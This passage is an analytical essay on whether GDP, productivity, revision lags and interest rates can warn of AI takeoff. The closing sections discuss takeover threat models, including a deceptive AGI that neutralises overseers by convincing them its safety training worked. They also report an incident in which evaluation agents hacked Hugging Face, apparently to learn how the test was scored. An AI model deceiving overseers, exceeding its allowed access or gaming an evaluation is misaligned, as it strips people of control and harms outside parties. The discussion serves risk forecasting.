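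When software becomes 10,000 times cheaper, a family that spends most of its income on rent doesn't become 10,000 times richer, so GDP figures that show a much smaller gain aren't necessarily wrong. But they are then a poor guide to what AI can do. The same drop in cost could let a small group write attack programs that previously only a government could afford, and the growth figures would hardly differ from those after a tenfold drop.

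New products and improvements in quality are also hard to measure. Sytsma explains that when statisticians miss an improvement in quality, they overstate inflation and understate real growth. The output of a hospital or law firm is harder to count than that of a car factory, and many digital services are free to use. If a free chatbot gives someone advice that a lawyer would have charged $200 for, measured output may fall by $200 even though the person still gets the advice.

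### Growth from the AI investment boom

Output can also rise before AI makes anyone more productive, because the equipment needed to run it counts as investment as soon as companies buy it. The calculation is

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) describes imports as "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP" in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). Imports are subtracted because consumption and investment include foreign products. If a company spends $1 billion on servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion, and US GDP doesn't change. If it pays American builders $1 billion for a data centre, GDP rises by about $1 billion, less the cost of any imported materials.

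The third quarter of 2026 shows both effects. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the second official estimate, and business investment grew almost four times as fast. The breakdown comes from 牛 (2026), in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, a Chinese news report on the figures:

| Part of US output, third quarter of 2026 | Growth at an annual rate |
|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 4.2% |
| Business investment, excluding housing | 16.1% |
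| Equipment | 21.8% |
| Software, research and other intellectual property | 13.6% |

Net exports subtracted 3.21 percentage points from growth, about 2.6 of them because of higher imports. Private demand, which excludes trade, inventories and government spending, rose at a rate of 5.8%, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). American households and firms increased their purchases faster than the country increased its production.

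Analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, estimated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth. They calculated that semiconductors, computers, components and telecommunications equipment made up 28% of all imports. Some buyers were rushing to import before a tariff took effect in December. But if American companies hadn't bought the equipment, GDP would have been about the same, because investment would have been lower along with imports.

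In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. The comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, most of which happens in the United States, so the boom's net contribution was probably positive. But it was much smaller than the investment figures suggest.

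The boom may also be displacing other activity. Baker notes that construction of business structures other than data centres has been falling since early 2025. Housing investment fell at a 3.3% rate in the third quarter, mainly because of high mortgage rates (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Some of the workers and money that went into AI would otherwise have produced something else, so even the domestic part of AI investment isn't all extra output.

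Expectations about AI also raise consumption, because shareholders feel richer and spend more when share prices rise. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that Americans spend 2.7 cents more for each additional dollar of share wealth, and that this extra spending accounts for about half of the 2% growth in consumption in 2025. At that rate, a $1 trillion rise in share wealth adds $27 billion to spending. Investors only need to expect AI to pay off for this to happen.

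The lowest forecasts of AI's effect are that the economy will produce about 1% more after ten years of using it. High investment in AI now doesn't rule these forecasts out, because companies could spend enormous sums on data centres and still end up with a gain of 1%. The Council of Economic Advisers suggested that it seemed to, after calculating that AI investment raised US GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, before any productivity gains.

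Estevão concludes that GDP overstates AI's immediate contribution because it counts the huge outlays, and understates its wider effect because it misses gains that spread to other firms. The two errors needn't cancel out, since the first is largest while companies are building and the second may grow as more firms use AI. If takeoff is measured by output, the investment boom could make it seem to have started before it has, since construction alone might temporarily push growth past Davidson's 5% starting point.

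### Productivity and adoption in 2026

Output per hour of work, or labour productivity, is a better guide than total output to whether AI is changing how people produce things. The recent US figures are above the average of the past decade:

| Measure | Productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Average over the past decade | 1.4% a year |
| Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2025 | 2.7% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
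| Third quarter of 2026 alone, at an annual rate | 3.6% |
| Manufacturing, third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate | 0.3% |

The figure for the year to the third quarter comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), and the two quarterly figures from Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The yearly figure deserves more weight because output and hours both fluctuate, which can make a single quarter misleading.

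According to Ma, Brynjolfsson argued in February that the economy was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase". Officials had just cut their estimate of US jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Output had grown at a healthy rate despite the smaller job gains, so output per worker must have risen. Brynjolfsson acknowledged that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth. AI also may not be the cause, because output can grow faster than hours worked when businesses add other kinds of equipment or when the economy shifts towards industries that need few workers.

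The later data only partly support his claim. Productivity growth of 2.1% is 50% higher than the average of the past decade, but it is below his estimate for 2025, and growth should be rising during a harvest. Baker points out that growth of around 2% is still slower than in the 1990s technology boom and the decades after the Second World War. Quarterly growth was 3.6%, much higher than the slightly over 2% Baker had expected, but the yearly figure fits his description well.

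More equipment can raise output per hour even if firms use it no more efficiently than before. Economists therefore divide productivity growth into the effects of a more skilled workforce, more capital per worker (capital deepening), and a remainder called total factor productivity, which reflects new technology and better organisation. Sytsma found that from the 2010s to the 2023–2025 period, the contribution of capital deepening rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year and that of workforce skills from 0.2 to 0.4, while total factor productivity improved only modestly. Most of the improvement in productivity growth came from capital deepening. If the J-curve applies, the statistics understate total factor productivity at this stage, but nobody knows by how much.

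Adoption surveys help explain why the effect is still small. Brookings reports on a survey, published in February 2026, of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms actively used AI, but roughly 90% had seen no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled what they got done in that time, they would gain the equivalent of 1.5 hours' work, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

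In its February 2026 data, the US Census Bureau found a much lower rate of use, with about 17.5% of American businesses having used AI in at least one business function in the previous two weeks. The two surveys asked different questions of different kinds of firm, and a business can count as an adopter in either one because an employee drafts emails with a chatbot. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. It then widened the question, so part of any rise since then comes from the new wording. How deeply firms use AI matters for productivity at least as much as how many use it, and the surveys measure depth poorly.

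The signs are stronger in particular industries. Stephen Brown, an economist at Capital Economics quoted by Ma, noted that output in US information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell, and concluded that AI was making a large contribution. Brynjolfsson has found a small group of "power users" who have AI agents carry out whole processes, finishing in hours what used to take weeks. This industry and these users were likely to benefit first, so their gains may be a poor guide to how soon a hospital or a building firm will see the same.

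### Whether the delay is getting shorter

AI has reached users faster than electricity did. Firms can try a new model over their existing internet connection. OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in a year. Agents that can use a company's existing software the way an employee does may also require less reorganisation than earlier tools did. AI Frontiers suggests that AI might automate compliance work too. If so, it could remove some of the barriers to its own adoption, which electric motors and early computers could not do.

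It is less clear that firms are turning use into higher output any sooner. Four years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, US productivity growth is somewhat above its recent average, but economists can't trace most of the increase to AI. The figures might look much the same at this point even if the full delay turned out to be 20 years, as it was with computers. AI Frontiers judged in May 2026 that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics, and suggested watching whether AI spreads into heavily regulated industries such as health care. The executives in the February survey expected noticeable effects on productivity and employment within three years, a forecast that can be tested sooner.

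A shorter delay wouldn't necessarily bring the economy closer to the frontier. Suppose ordinary firms are two years behind the best models while METR's time horizon doubles every seven months. The best models' time horizon is then about 3.4 doublings ahead of what firms use, or roughly 11 times as long. If the delay falls to one year but the doubling time falls to three and a half months, the ratio is still about 11.

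Davidson points out that if delays shorten, AI's economic impact can also be more sudden than its technical progress. Suppose a capability that appears in 2026 takes ten years to spread, and a much stronger one that appears in 2030 takes only six. Both come into wide use in 2036, so four years of progress reach the economy at the same time, after a decade in which it barely showed in the output figures.

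## How late GDP figures arrive and how far they are revised

Even after AI begins to raise output, statisticians need time to measure the increase. The first estimate of American GDP comes out about a month after the quarter ends, a short delay compared with the decades that factories took to reorganise around electric motors. But that estimate is based on incomplete data, and later revisions can turn a reported fall in output into a rise.

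### How statisticians build a GDP figure

BEA publishes its estimate of each quarter's growth several times as better data arrive. The schedule below comes from *The Reliability of BEA Statistics* (BEA 2026), which reviews 25 years of BEA's revisions, and from the summary in BEA's *Spotlight on GDP Estimates*.

| Estimate | Timing | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | About 30 days after the quarter ends | A first figure, partly based on projections |
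| Second | About 60 days | Fuller data in place of some projections |
| Third | About 90 days | More complete data again |
| Annual update | Every September | Annual surveys and tax data |
| Comprehensive update | About every five years | The five-yearly Economic Census, with new definitions and methods |

For the advance estimate, statisticians have to guess at whatever the surveys haven't yet covered. For the third quarter of 2017, BEA had three months of data on consumer spending on goods, shipments of capital equipment and trade in goods, according to a BEA note carried by the news service MNI. For some other major series, it had only two months and made assumptions about the third. According to *Reliability of GDP and Related NIPA Estimates* (2002), BEA used to extrapolate the third month of goods trade and inventories as well, two of the more volatile parts of GDP.

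Nobody can observe true GDP, so BEA's economists cannot measure an estimate's error and instead study how much later estimates differ from earlier ones. BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023) puts the average revision, ignoring direction, at 0.5 percentage points from the advance estimate to the second, 0.6 from the advance to the third, and about 1.2 from the advance to the latest available. The early revisions have been shrinking and are now less than half as large as in 2010–2014.

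These errors are small enough that the early estimates get the direction of growth right 95% of the time. But they correctly place growth above, near or below its trend only about 78% of the time, and for anyone watching for a takeoff, growth relative to trend matters more than its direction.

The parts of GDP most closely tied to AI are also the hardest to measure early. The following averages for 1999–2022 come from Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*:

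| Part of real US output | Average revision to its growth rate, advance to latest estimate |
|---|---|
| Total GDP | 1.2 points |
| Consumer spending | 1.1 points |
| Equipment, software and other intellectual property | 4.7 points |
| Business structures | 8.3 points |

An early report that investment in servers or data centres has jumped by a few points could therefore disappear in later estimates.

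### The third quarter of 2026

On 29 October 2026, BEA estimated that the US economy had grown at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. On 25 November it raised the third-quarter figure to 4.3%, which increased the apparent acceleration from the second quarter from 1.2 percentage points to 2.1.

*Trump demands investigation into GDP data revisions* (Brown, 2026) reports that BEA attributed the revision to updated data on software prices and retail sales. BEA's estimate of growth in business investment rose to 16.1%, from the 12.7% reported in October in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). The software price update shows how much a growth figure can depend on the deflator. If firms spend $100 billion on software and statisticians then learn that software prices were 2% lower than they had assumed, estimated real investment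 rises by about 2%, although the firms bought exactly the same software.

An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a whole year, so it makes a revision look larger than its effect on output. EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026) reports that 4.3% at an annual rate is 1.1% in the quarter. The revision of 0.9 percentage points added about 0.2% to the level of output.

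The revision was large, but it fell just inside the 90% range of −0.87 to +1.07 points that Fixler and colleagues calculate from past changes between the first two estimates. President Trump nevertheless called the October figure "FAKE", alleged without evidence that officials had deliberately understated growth before the midterm elections, and demanded an investigation. An official figure can serve as a public warning only if people accept it, and accusations like this make them less likely to.

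Other recent quarters have changed by similar amounts:

| Quarter | Earlier estimate of growth | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2022 | −0.6% | 0.3% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.4% | 0.7%, then 0.2% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024) made the change for 2022 more than two years after the quarter ended, and also raised full-year 2023 growth from 2.5% to 2.9%. BEA (2026) reported the first cut to the figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 in a March release. The 0.2% figure comes from a chart that Brown published in November.

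BEA also measures output by adding up incomes instead of spending, and in principle the two totals should match. For the second quarter of 2026, the income measure in the August release (BEA, 2026) already showed growth of 2.2%, the rate to which BEA later revised GDP growth. The income measure isn't a better guide in general, however, because its early estimates usually change by more than those for GDP.

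Government shutdowns can also halt publication. One delayed the first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 until 23 December, twelve weeks after the quarter ended, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025).

### Job counts and productivity

Errors in counting jobs affect output per hour as much as errors in GDP do. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates employment each month from a survey of employers. Once a year it corrects the count using the unemployment insurance tax records that nearly all employers file (BLS 2026). This correction, called a benchmark revision, also changes past figures for hours and wages, according to EPI.

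In February 2026 the benchmark revision cut the seasonally adjusted job count for March 2025 by 898,000, or 0.6%, according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Such revisions had averaged 0.2% over the previous ten years. If output and average hours per job stay the same, 0.6% fewer jobs means about 0.6% more output per hour. If all of that fell in a single year, it would add 0.6 points to measured productivity growth, which averaged 1.4% over the past decade. The increase would come from removing jobs that never existed from the count, without anyone becoming more productive.

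The main revisions to output and employment also come at different times of year, which can create a productivity gain that later disappears. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that AI's "harvest phase" had begun, relying partly on a revision that removed 403,000 of the jobs added in 2025, or about 0.25% of employment. BEA has since cut its estimate of growth in the last quarter of 2025 from an annual rate of 1.4% to 0.2%, which lowers output at the end of the year by about 0.3%. Unless revisions to earlier quarters offset this cut, it cancels the productivity gain from the smaller job count.

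The next correction may be much smaller. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) estimates that the count for March 2026 was too high by 79,000 jobs. The final figure is due in February 2027, 11 months after the date it describes.

### World output

World figures take longer because they depend on the countries that report last. The IMF publishes an estimate of the previous year's growth in January, before many countries have reported their final quarter, and a fuller one in April. The first reasonably complete figure for a calendar year therefore arrives more than three months after the year ends.

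Later revisions can be very large for individual countries. In 2014, Nigeria updated the base year and coverage of its accounts, which raised its estimated GDP by 89%. Much of the increase came from activities such as telecommunications and film, which the old accounts had largely missed. A change in the level of GDP needn't alter its growth rate, but Nigeria's case shows that official output can omit new industries for a long time in a country with limited statistics. New price surveys also change the purchasing-power rates that the IMF uses to weight countries, which changes the world growth rate.

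### Why one quarter can't show a new trend

Quarterly growth varies widely even when the trend is steady. In the 1983–2002 data studied in *Reliability of the NIPA Estimates of U.S. Economic Activity* (Fixler and Grimm, 2005), it averaged 3.4% at an annual rate, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points and a range of −3.0% to 9.3%. A quarter at 4.3% is well within that range. More recently, growth was 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 and 4% in the second.

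Averaging over several quarters reduces the noise. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of s, the average of n quarters has a typical error of s/√n. A common test for a change in trend asks whether the new average differs from the old one by at least twice that error. To detect a change of size d, this requires roughly

Number of quarters = (2s / d)²

The table shows the formula's results for the noise in Fixler and Grimm's data and for the 1999–2022 standard deviation of 5.9 points, which includes the pandemic. The 5.9-point figure is for growth before inflation adjustment, so it is only a rough guide.

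| Rise in trend growth | Quarters needed with noise of 2.4 points | Quarters needed with noise of 5.9 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 23 | 140 |
| 2 points | 6 | 35 |
| 4 points | 2 | 9 |
| 16 points, such as from 3% to 19% | 1 | 1 |

Economists were slow to recognise a small rise in American productivity growth around 1995, from roughly 1.5% a year to 2.5%. By this formula, an observer who looked only at growth rates would have needed until about 2001 to be confident that growth had risen.

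Economists can better detect changes in the productivity trend by using other data as well. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), James Kahn and Robert Rich combined productivity with other variables, such as consumption and wages, that should follow the same long-run trend. Their model could detect a change in that trend within a year or two. But in 2006 they judged that the trend was still strong despite weak recent figures, whereas economists now usually date the end of the productivity boom to around 2004 or 2005.

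The productivity figures for 2026 are even harder to interpret. Productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, 0.7 percentage points above the average of the past decade. With noise of 2.4 points, confirming a change that small would take about 12 years. The data are consistent with both an early AI boom and no change.

A jump in growth from 3% to 19%, the average annual rate needed to double output in four years, would be obvious in the first quarter's figure. Its cause would still need explaining, because a recovery from a deep slump can briefly produce growth that fast, as it did in 2020. A gradual rise would take longer to detect. If growth were 5% throughout the first year and 10% at the start of the second, it wouldn't pass the two-error test until the fifth quarter, even for someone who knew when the acceleration began. The advance estimate for that quarter would appear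 about 16 months after the acceleration started.

Confirming a doubling takes longer still, because the doubling has to finish first. If output completed a four-year doubling in December 2030, the IMF's fuller estimate would appear in April 2031. If a one-year doubling began in January 2031, output would already have grown by another 20% or so by then. At 3% annual growth, the same delay would matter far less, because output would have grown by less than 1%.

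### Faster economic signals

AI companies' revenue is one of the earliest signs of economic impact, because a company knows its sales within days and often announces them within months. It can also show rapid growth that is still too small to affect GDP. If OpenAI's revenue kept tripling each year from its present 0.04% of world output, it would equal 1% of today's world output in just under three years, and observers could follow the trend throughout. But revenue is a poor measure of AI's total contribution, because it misses internal deployment and includes money that AI companies pass on to their suppliers.

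Adoption surveys also come out quickly, but they count light and heavy users of AI the same way, so measured adoption could level off just as AI's effect on output began to grow.

A nowcast estimates GDP for a quarter before the official figure exists. The best-known American nowcast, described in the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026), begins about 90 days before the advance estimate. It forecasts 13 parts of GDP from monthly data, using methods similar to BEA's, and adds them up without judgmental adjustments. Its last forecast before each official release has missed by an average of 0.77 percentage points.

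For the third quarter of 2026, the nowcast was 4.7% on 3 September, 3.7% on 1 October and 3.3% on 28 October. BEA announced 3.4% the next day. The last nowcast was within 0.1 points of that announcement but a full point below the figure BEA published in November. A nowcast removes some of the publication lag but shares most of the weaknesses of the early data. On 1 December, the Atlanta Fed (2026) put fourth-quarter growth at 3.1%, which would be a slowdown. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reports that a slightly earlier version of the nowcast showed underlying private demand slowing much more, from 5.8% to 2.9%.

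Share prices change within seconds of new information and reflect expectations about many years of profits, but they are difficult to read as a forecast of takeoff. Investors may expect large profits for chipmakers without expecting world output to accelerate, or expect AI to transform the world while competition eliminates most of the profits. Faster growth would probably also raise interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today, and AI that threatened human survival would be even worse for shareholders.

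### What interest rates might reveal

Because share prices are ambiguous, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), they argued that long-term real rates should rise well before transformative AI arrives. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the information available to investors.

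The argument uses a standard equation from growth theory:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth in consumption, ρ is how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't be alive, and γ is how strongly they prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today and some reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. Expecting either beneficial or catastrophic AI should therefore raise real rates, though the two could push share prices in opposite directions.

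With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the real rate is 3% if expected growth is 2%, and 20% if expected growth is 19%. Chow and colleagues observed that long-term real rates were low in early 2023 and concluded that investors didn't expect transformative AI within about 30 years. If the investors were wrong, anyone who knew it could profit by betting on higher rates.

One objection is that winning a bet on the end of the world is useless. Chow and colleagues answered that the bet would pay off earlier, as soon as other investors became worried and rates rose. This is convincing only if they become worried early enough, and investors can be slow to take unfamiliar dangers seriously. American share prices were still reaching record highs in mid-February 2020, after the coronavirus had shut down much of China.

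Expecting AI might also make people save more. Workers who think AI will take their jobs have a reason to build up savings, and people who think wages will become worthless have a reason to acquire as many assets as possible beforehand. These motives would push interest rates down and could hide the effect of higher expected growth. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), found that long-term US bond yields typically fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. This is the opposite of what a simple reading of *AGI and the EMH* would predict, though it doesn't settle which motive was at work.

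There is a further problem if investors think a takeoff is possible but unlikely. Suppose they are certain of 2% growth for ten years, and then expect either more of the same or a permanent move to 19%. Under the equation's assumptions, the yield on a 30-year inflation-protected bond depends on the probability they give to the second outcome:

| Probability of 19% growth starting in ten years | 30-year real yield |
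|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 14.3% |

A 10% chance of a takeoff raises the yield by only about a third of a percentage point. Most of the bond's value comes from scenarios where growth stays ordinary and the payment still matters to the owner, so investors still buy it at nearly the old price. Low real rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think a takeoff is likely, but very weak evidence that they have ruled one out.

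Interest rates were rising in late 2026, and Brown reports that strong growth had strengthened the case for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise them further. This is weak evidence about expectations of AGI. The Federal Reserve sets a short-term rate that isn't adjusted for inflation, and it had an ordinary reason to raise it, since consumer prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year earlier. Companies borrowing to build data centres can also push up long-term real rates, even if the data centres never earn more than an ordinary return. Investors were not demanding anything close to the 14% in the table's last row. A rise of a third of a percentage point could reflect a new belief in takeoff, but inflation, government borrowing or the construction boom could easily cause one that large.

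## Whether danger can come before growth accelerates

Economic figures can serve as a warning about AI only if growth picks up while people can still act. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that growth may pick up too late. He wrote that the point of no return could come years before growth accelerates, years after, or at about the same time, so the date of one is a poor guide to the date of the other. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that the point of no return would probably come first, and that most of the risk from AI lies in scenarios where it does.

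### Two effects, each with its own delay

Kokotajlo's first premise is that faster growth would come from better AI. He thought other possible causes, such as fusion power and space mining, were very unlikely to speed up the world economy within 20 years. Growth will therefore accelerate some time after AI becomes able to accelerate it. The data-centre boom of 2026 is a partial exception, because spending on AI can raise growth before the AI does anything useful. But construction alone won't double world output in four years, so the premise holds for the growth Christiano's rule is about.

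A point of no return caused by AI would also follow some time after AI gained the relevant capabilities. These may be different capabilities, and the delay may be different too:

Date growth accelerates = date AI could raise growth + diffusion lag

Date of the point of no return = date AI becomes capable of causing it + delay before it does

The table shows how easily the order can change. The dates are only illustrations.

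| AI could raise growth | Diffusion lag | AI could cause a point of no return | Delay before it does | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 6 years | 2030 | 1 year | Point of no return, by 3 years |
| 2028 | 2 years | 2030 | 1 year | Growth, by 1 year |
| 2028 | 6 years | 2036 | 1 year | Growth, by 3 years |

In the top row, useful AI exists two years before dangerous AI, but the danger still comes first because a takeover takes less time than adopting a new technology. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects the two events to coincide has the burden of showing both that the capabilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

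Kokotajlo's argument is a convincing reason not to infer when AI will become dangerous from when growth will accelerate, or vice versa. It also answers the objection that transformative AI can't be five years away because, if it were, AI would already be raising growth. But uncertainty about which will come first is no more reason to expect danger before growth accelerates than after. To show that early danger is likely, Kokotajlo needs to describe plausible ways it could happen.

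### Routes to early danger

The route he describes in most detail is a political or military takeover. The skills this requires might be easier to develop than those needed to speed up the whole world economy. A takeover could also become affordable sooner. New capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems, and a political faction might pay $1 million a day for one brilliant adviser, while an AI that replaces office workers has to cost less than they do. Faster growth also requires new products and factories, which take years to design and build, but a war or a political struggle can end sooner.

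Kokotajlo thinks an AI might not need to take control of anything at first if it could neutralise the people who might stop it, for example by persuading officials that its safety training had worked. In 2020 he described those people as a tiny group of researchers who write blog posts. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly discussing limits on training, so an AI would have many more people to persuade.

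People could also cause danger before growth accelerates by using AI that has no goals of its own. A company that dismissed the risks might use its best systems to persuade others to dismiss them too, or persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that nobody could agree on safety measures. Destroying things can also be easier than producing them. By Kokotajlo's count, dozens of actors in 2020 could already cause an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, but none could accelerate the world economy.

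Powerful AI may also exist without being for sale. Kokotajlo imagined a kind of cold war in which superpowers keep most of the best AI research to themselves. Output could accelerate in such a world but doesn't, because the owners hoard the technology. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is a mild commercial example.

AI research tools could improve one another faster than the economy can adopt them. Suppose a tool that could raise world growth takes three years to spread, and a better one appears every six months. Developers will have built six better tools by the time the first affects the growth figures. If any of those six is dangerous, the danger will come before growth accelerates.

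### Two cases that the output rule misjudges

Kokotajlo describes two scenarios in which Christiano's rule misclassifies the takeoff. In one, AI improves gradually but takes several years to spread. Weaker systems earn huge profits, smaller failures give warning, many developers have comparable systems, and everyone is alarmed. Then a deceptive AGI neutralises its opponents before the earlier inventions have reached the whole economy. By the time those inventions raise output, research has produced something far stronger, and growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without a period at around 30%. The rule classes this takeoff as fast, although people had years of warning from signs other than output.

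In the other scenario, a government requisitions the country's major computing centres and works with a leading company to scale up existing designs. They produce a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It is poor at handling objects but good at science and predicting people, and it soon neutralises its opponents. It is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, and it still has to get around restrictions, so output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Under the rule, this takeoff counts as slow, although the danger comes suddenly.

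Falling prices make the second scenario less plausible than it was in 2020. Epoch AI's September 2026 post *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, an AGI that starts at $10,000 an hour costs about $770 after one year, $59 after two and less than $5 after three. For two or three years only governments and very rich companies could use it much, which may be long enough for a takeover. After that it would be cheap enough to replace workers on a large scale, so a gradual four-year doubling is harder to believe.

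### Whether broad automation comes before dangerous AI

The case for early danger is much weaker if AI transforms ordinary work well before it can do anything irreversible. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, gives two reasons to expect this.

Erdil and Barnett argue that research and development (R&D) contributes less to growth than people assume. US output per hour has grown by 1.9% a year since 1988, and they attribute about 0.4 percentage points of that, or roughly a fifth, to R&D. Investment in equipment and buildings accounts for about half. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. Companies that want to make money from AI therefore have reason to use it mostly for ordinary jobs.

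The other reason is that research is hard to automate completely. Erdil and Barnett reviewed 14 of a medical scientist's tasks and judged that only six needed abstract reasoning alone. The rest included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. By the time AI can do all of this, they argue, it will be able to do most other jobs too. They expect AI's effects to be "diffuse and salient", with several waves of disruptive automation before science and growth speed up dramatically. If they are right, the public would have plenty of warning.

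Their first reason concerns economic value, not danger. In the discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of the two restated the thesis as the claim that automating R&D alone would raise output much less than automating labour broadly. Kokotajlo could accept this. AI research employs a tiny part of the workforce, so automating it might make AI far more capable while adding almost nothing to output.

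Medical science is also a poor model for AI research, because most AI research happens on computers. Companies also have a strong incentive to automate AI research early. A commenter in the same discussion points out that money spent on automating one narrow task could instead fund 100,000 artificial researchers, who could then automate 100,000 tasks.

Erdil and Barnett reply that artificial researchers would soon run short of computing power for experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, adding more of one input helps less and less while the other stays fixed. One estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. Erdil and Barnett calculate that if the figure were the same for researchers and experiments, the feedback loop would stall before software became even ten times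 as efficient. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, read the evidence differently and conclude that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns and significantly accelerate AI progress. This part of the dispute remains open because nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't favour the order that Erdil and Barnett expected, because AI had gone further in AI research than in ordinary offices. Anthropic estimated that by August Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research, while most firms in the February survey of executives had seen no effect on productivity. AI hadn't replaced the researchers, though, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* answered "Not yet" when Epoch AI published it in October.

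### Whether danger has to wait for deployment

Growth could still come first if companies adopt AI quickly enough. According to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could then deploy a system and speed up the economy during the months or years before anyone builds a substantially better one. Kokotajlo found Christiano's examples helpful, but they didn't significantly change his mind.

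Christiano's answer requires AI adoption to be fast compared with AI progress, not just compared with the adoption of electricity. AI coding tools fit his description well, since a programmer can start using a new model on the day it comes out. But across most businesses, AI has so far improved faster than it has been adopted. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview to Fable 5 within about four months in 2026, and few businesses can reorganise in that time. Better agents may eventually do the reorganising, which could make Christiano's answer stronger.

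The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that danger will also arrive slowly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compared AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate its central claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Deployment takes time, so governments and companies have many chances to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to remain true even if AI begins to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system, where a better design can't remove them.

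If danger depends on the same slow deployment as growth, then the two delays in Kokotajlo's argument are similar and early danger becomes unlikely. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply this reasoning to deliberate misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly but is much more worried about its risks. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that their argument about misuse never relied on slow adoption, since an attacker can cause harm without going through an organisation's slow process of adopting AI. How much harm results depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

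Slow adoption of AI across the economy doesn't protect a hospital from a criminal with a good model. Narayanan and Kapoor think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, which limits how long restricting access can help. The delay before an attack is longer for biological weapons than for attacks on computer networks, which require much less than the materials, special equipment and practical skill needed to make a biological weapon.

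Systems can also cause harm before a developer releases them to anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A post in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter called it an accidental hack. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

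The break-in was far from a point of no return, but the agents attacked another company during a test that involved no customers. The slow spread of AI through the economy does not delay such tests, because they can start as soon as training ends. This is true even if one calls the test a deployment to keep the principle that risk begins with deployment.

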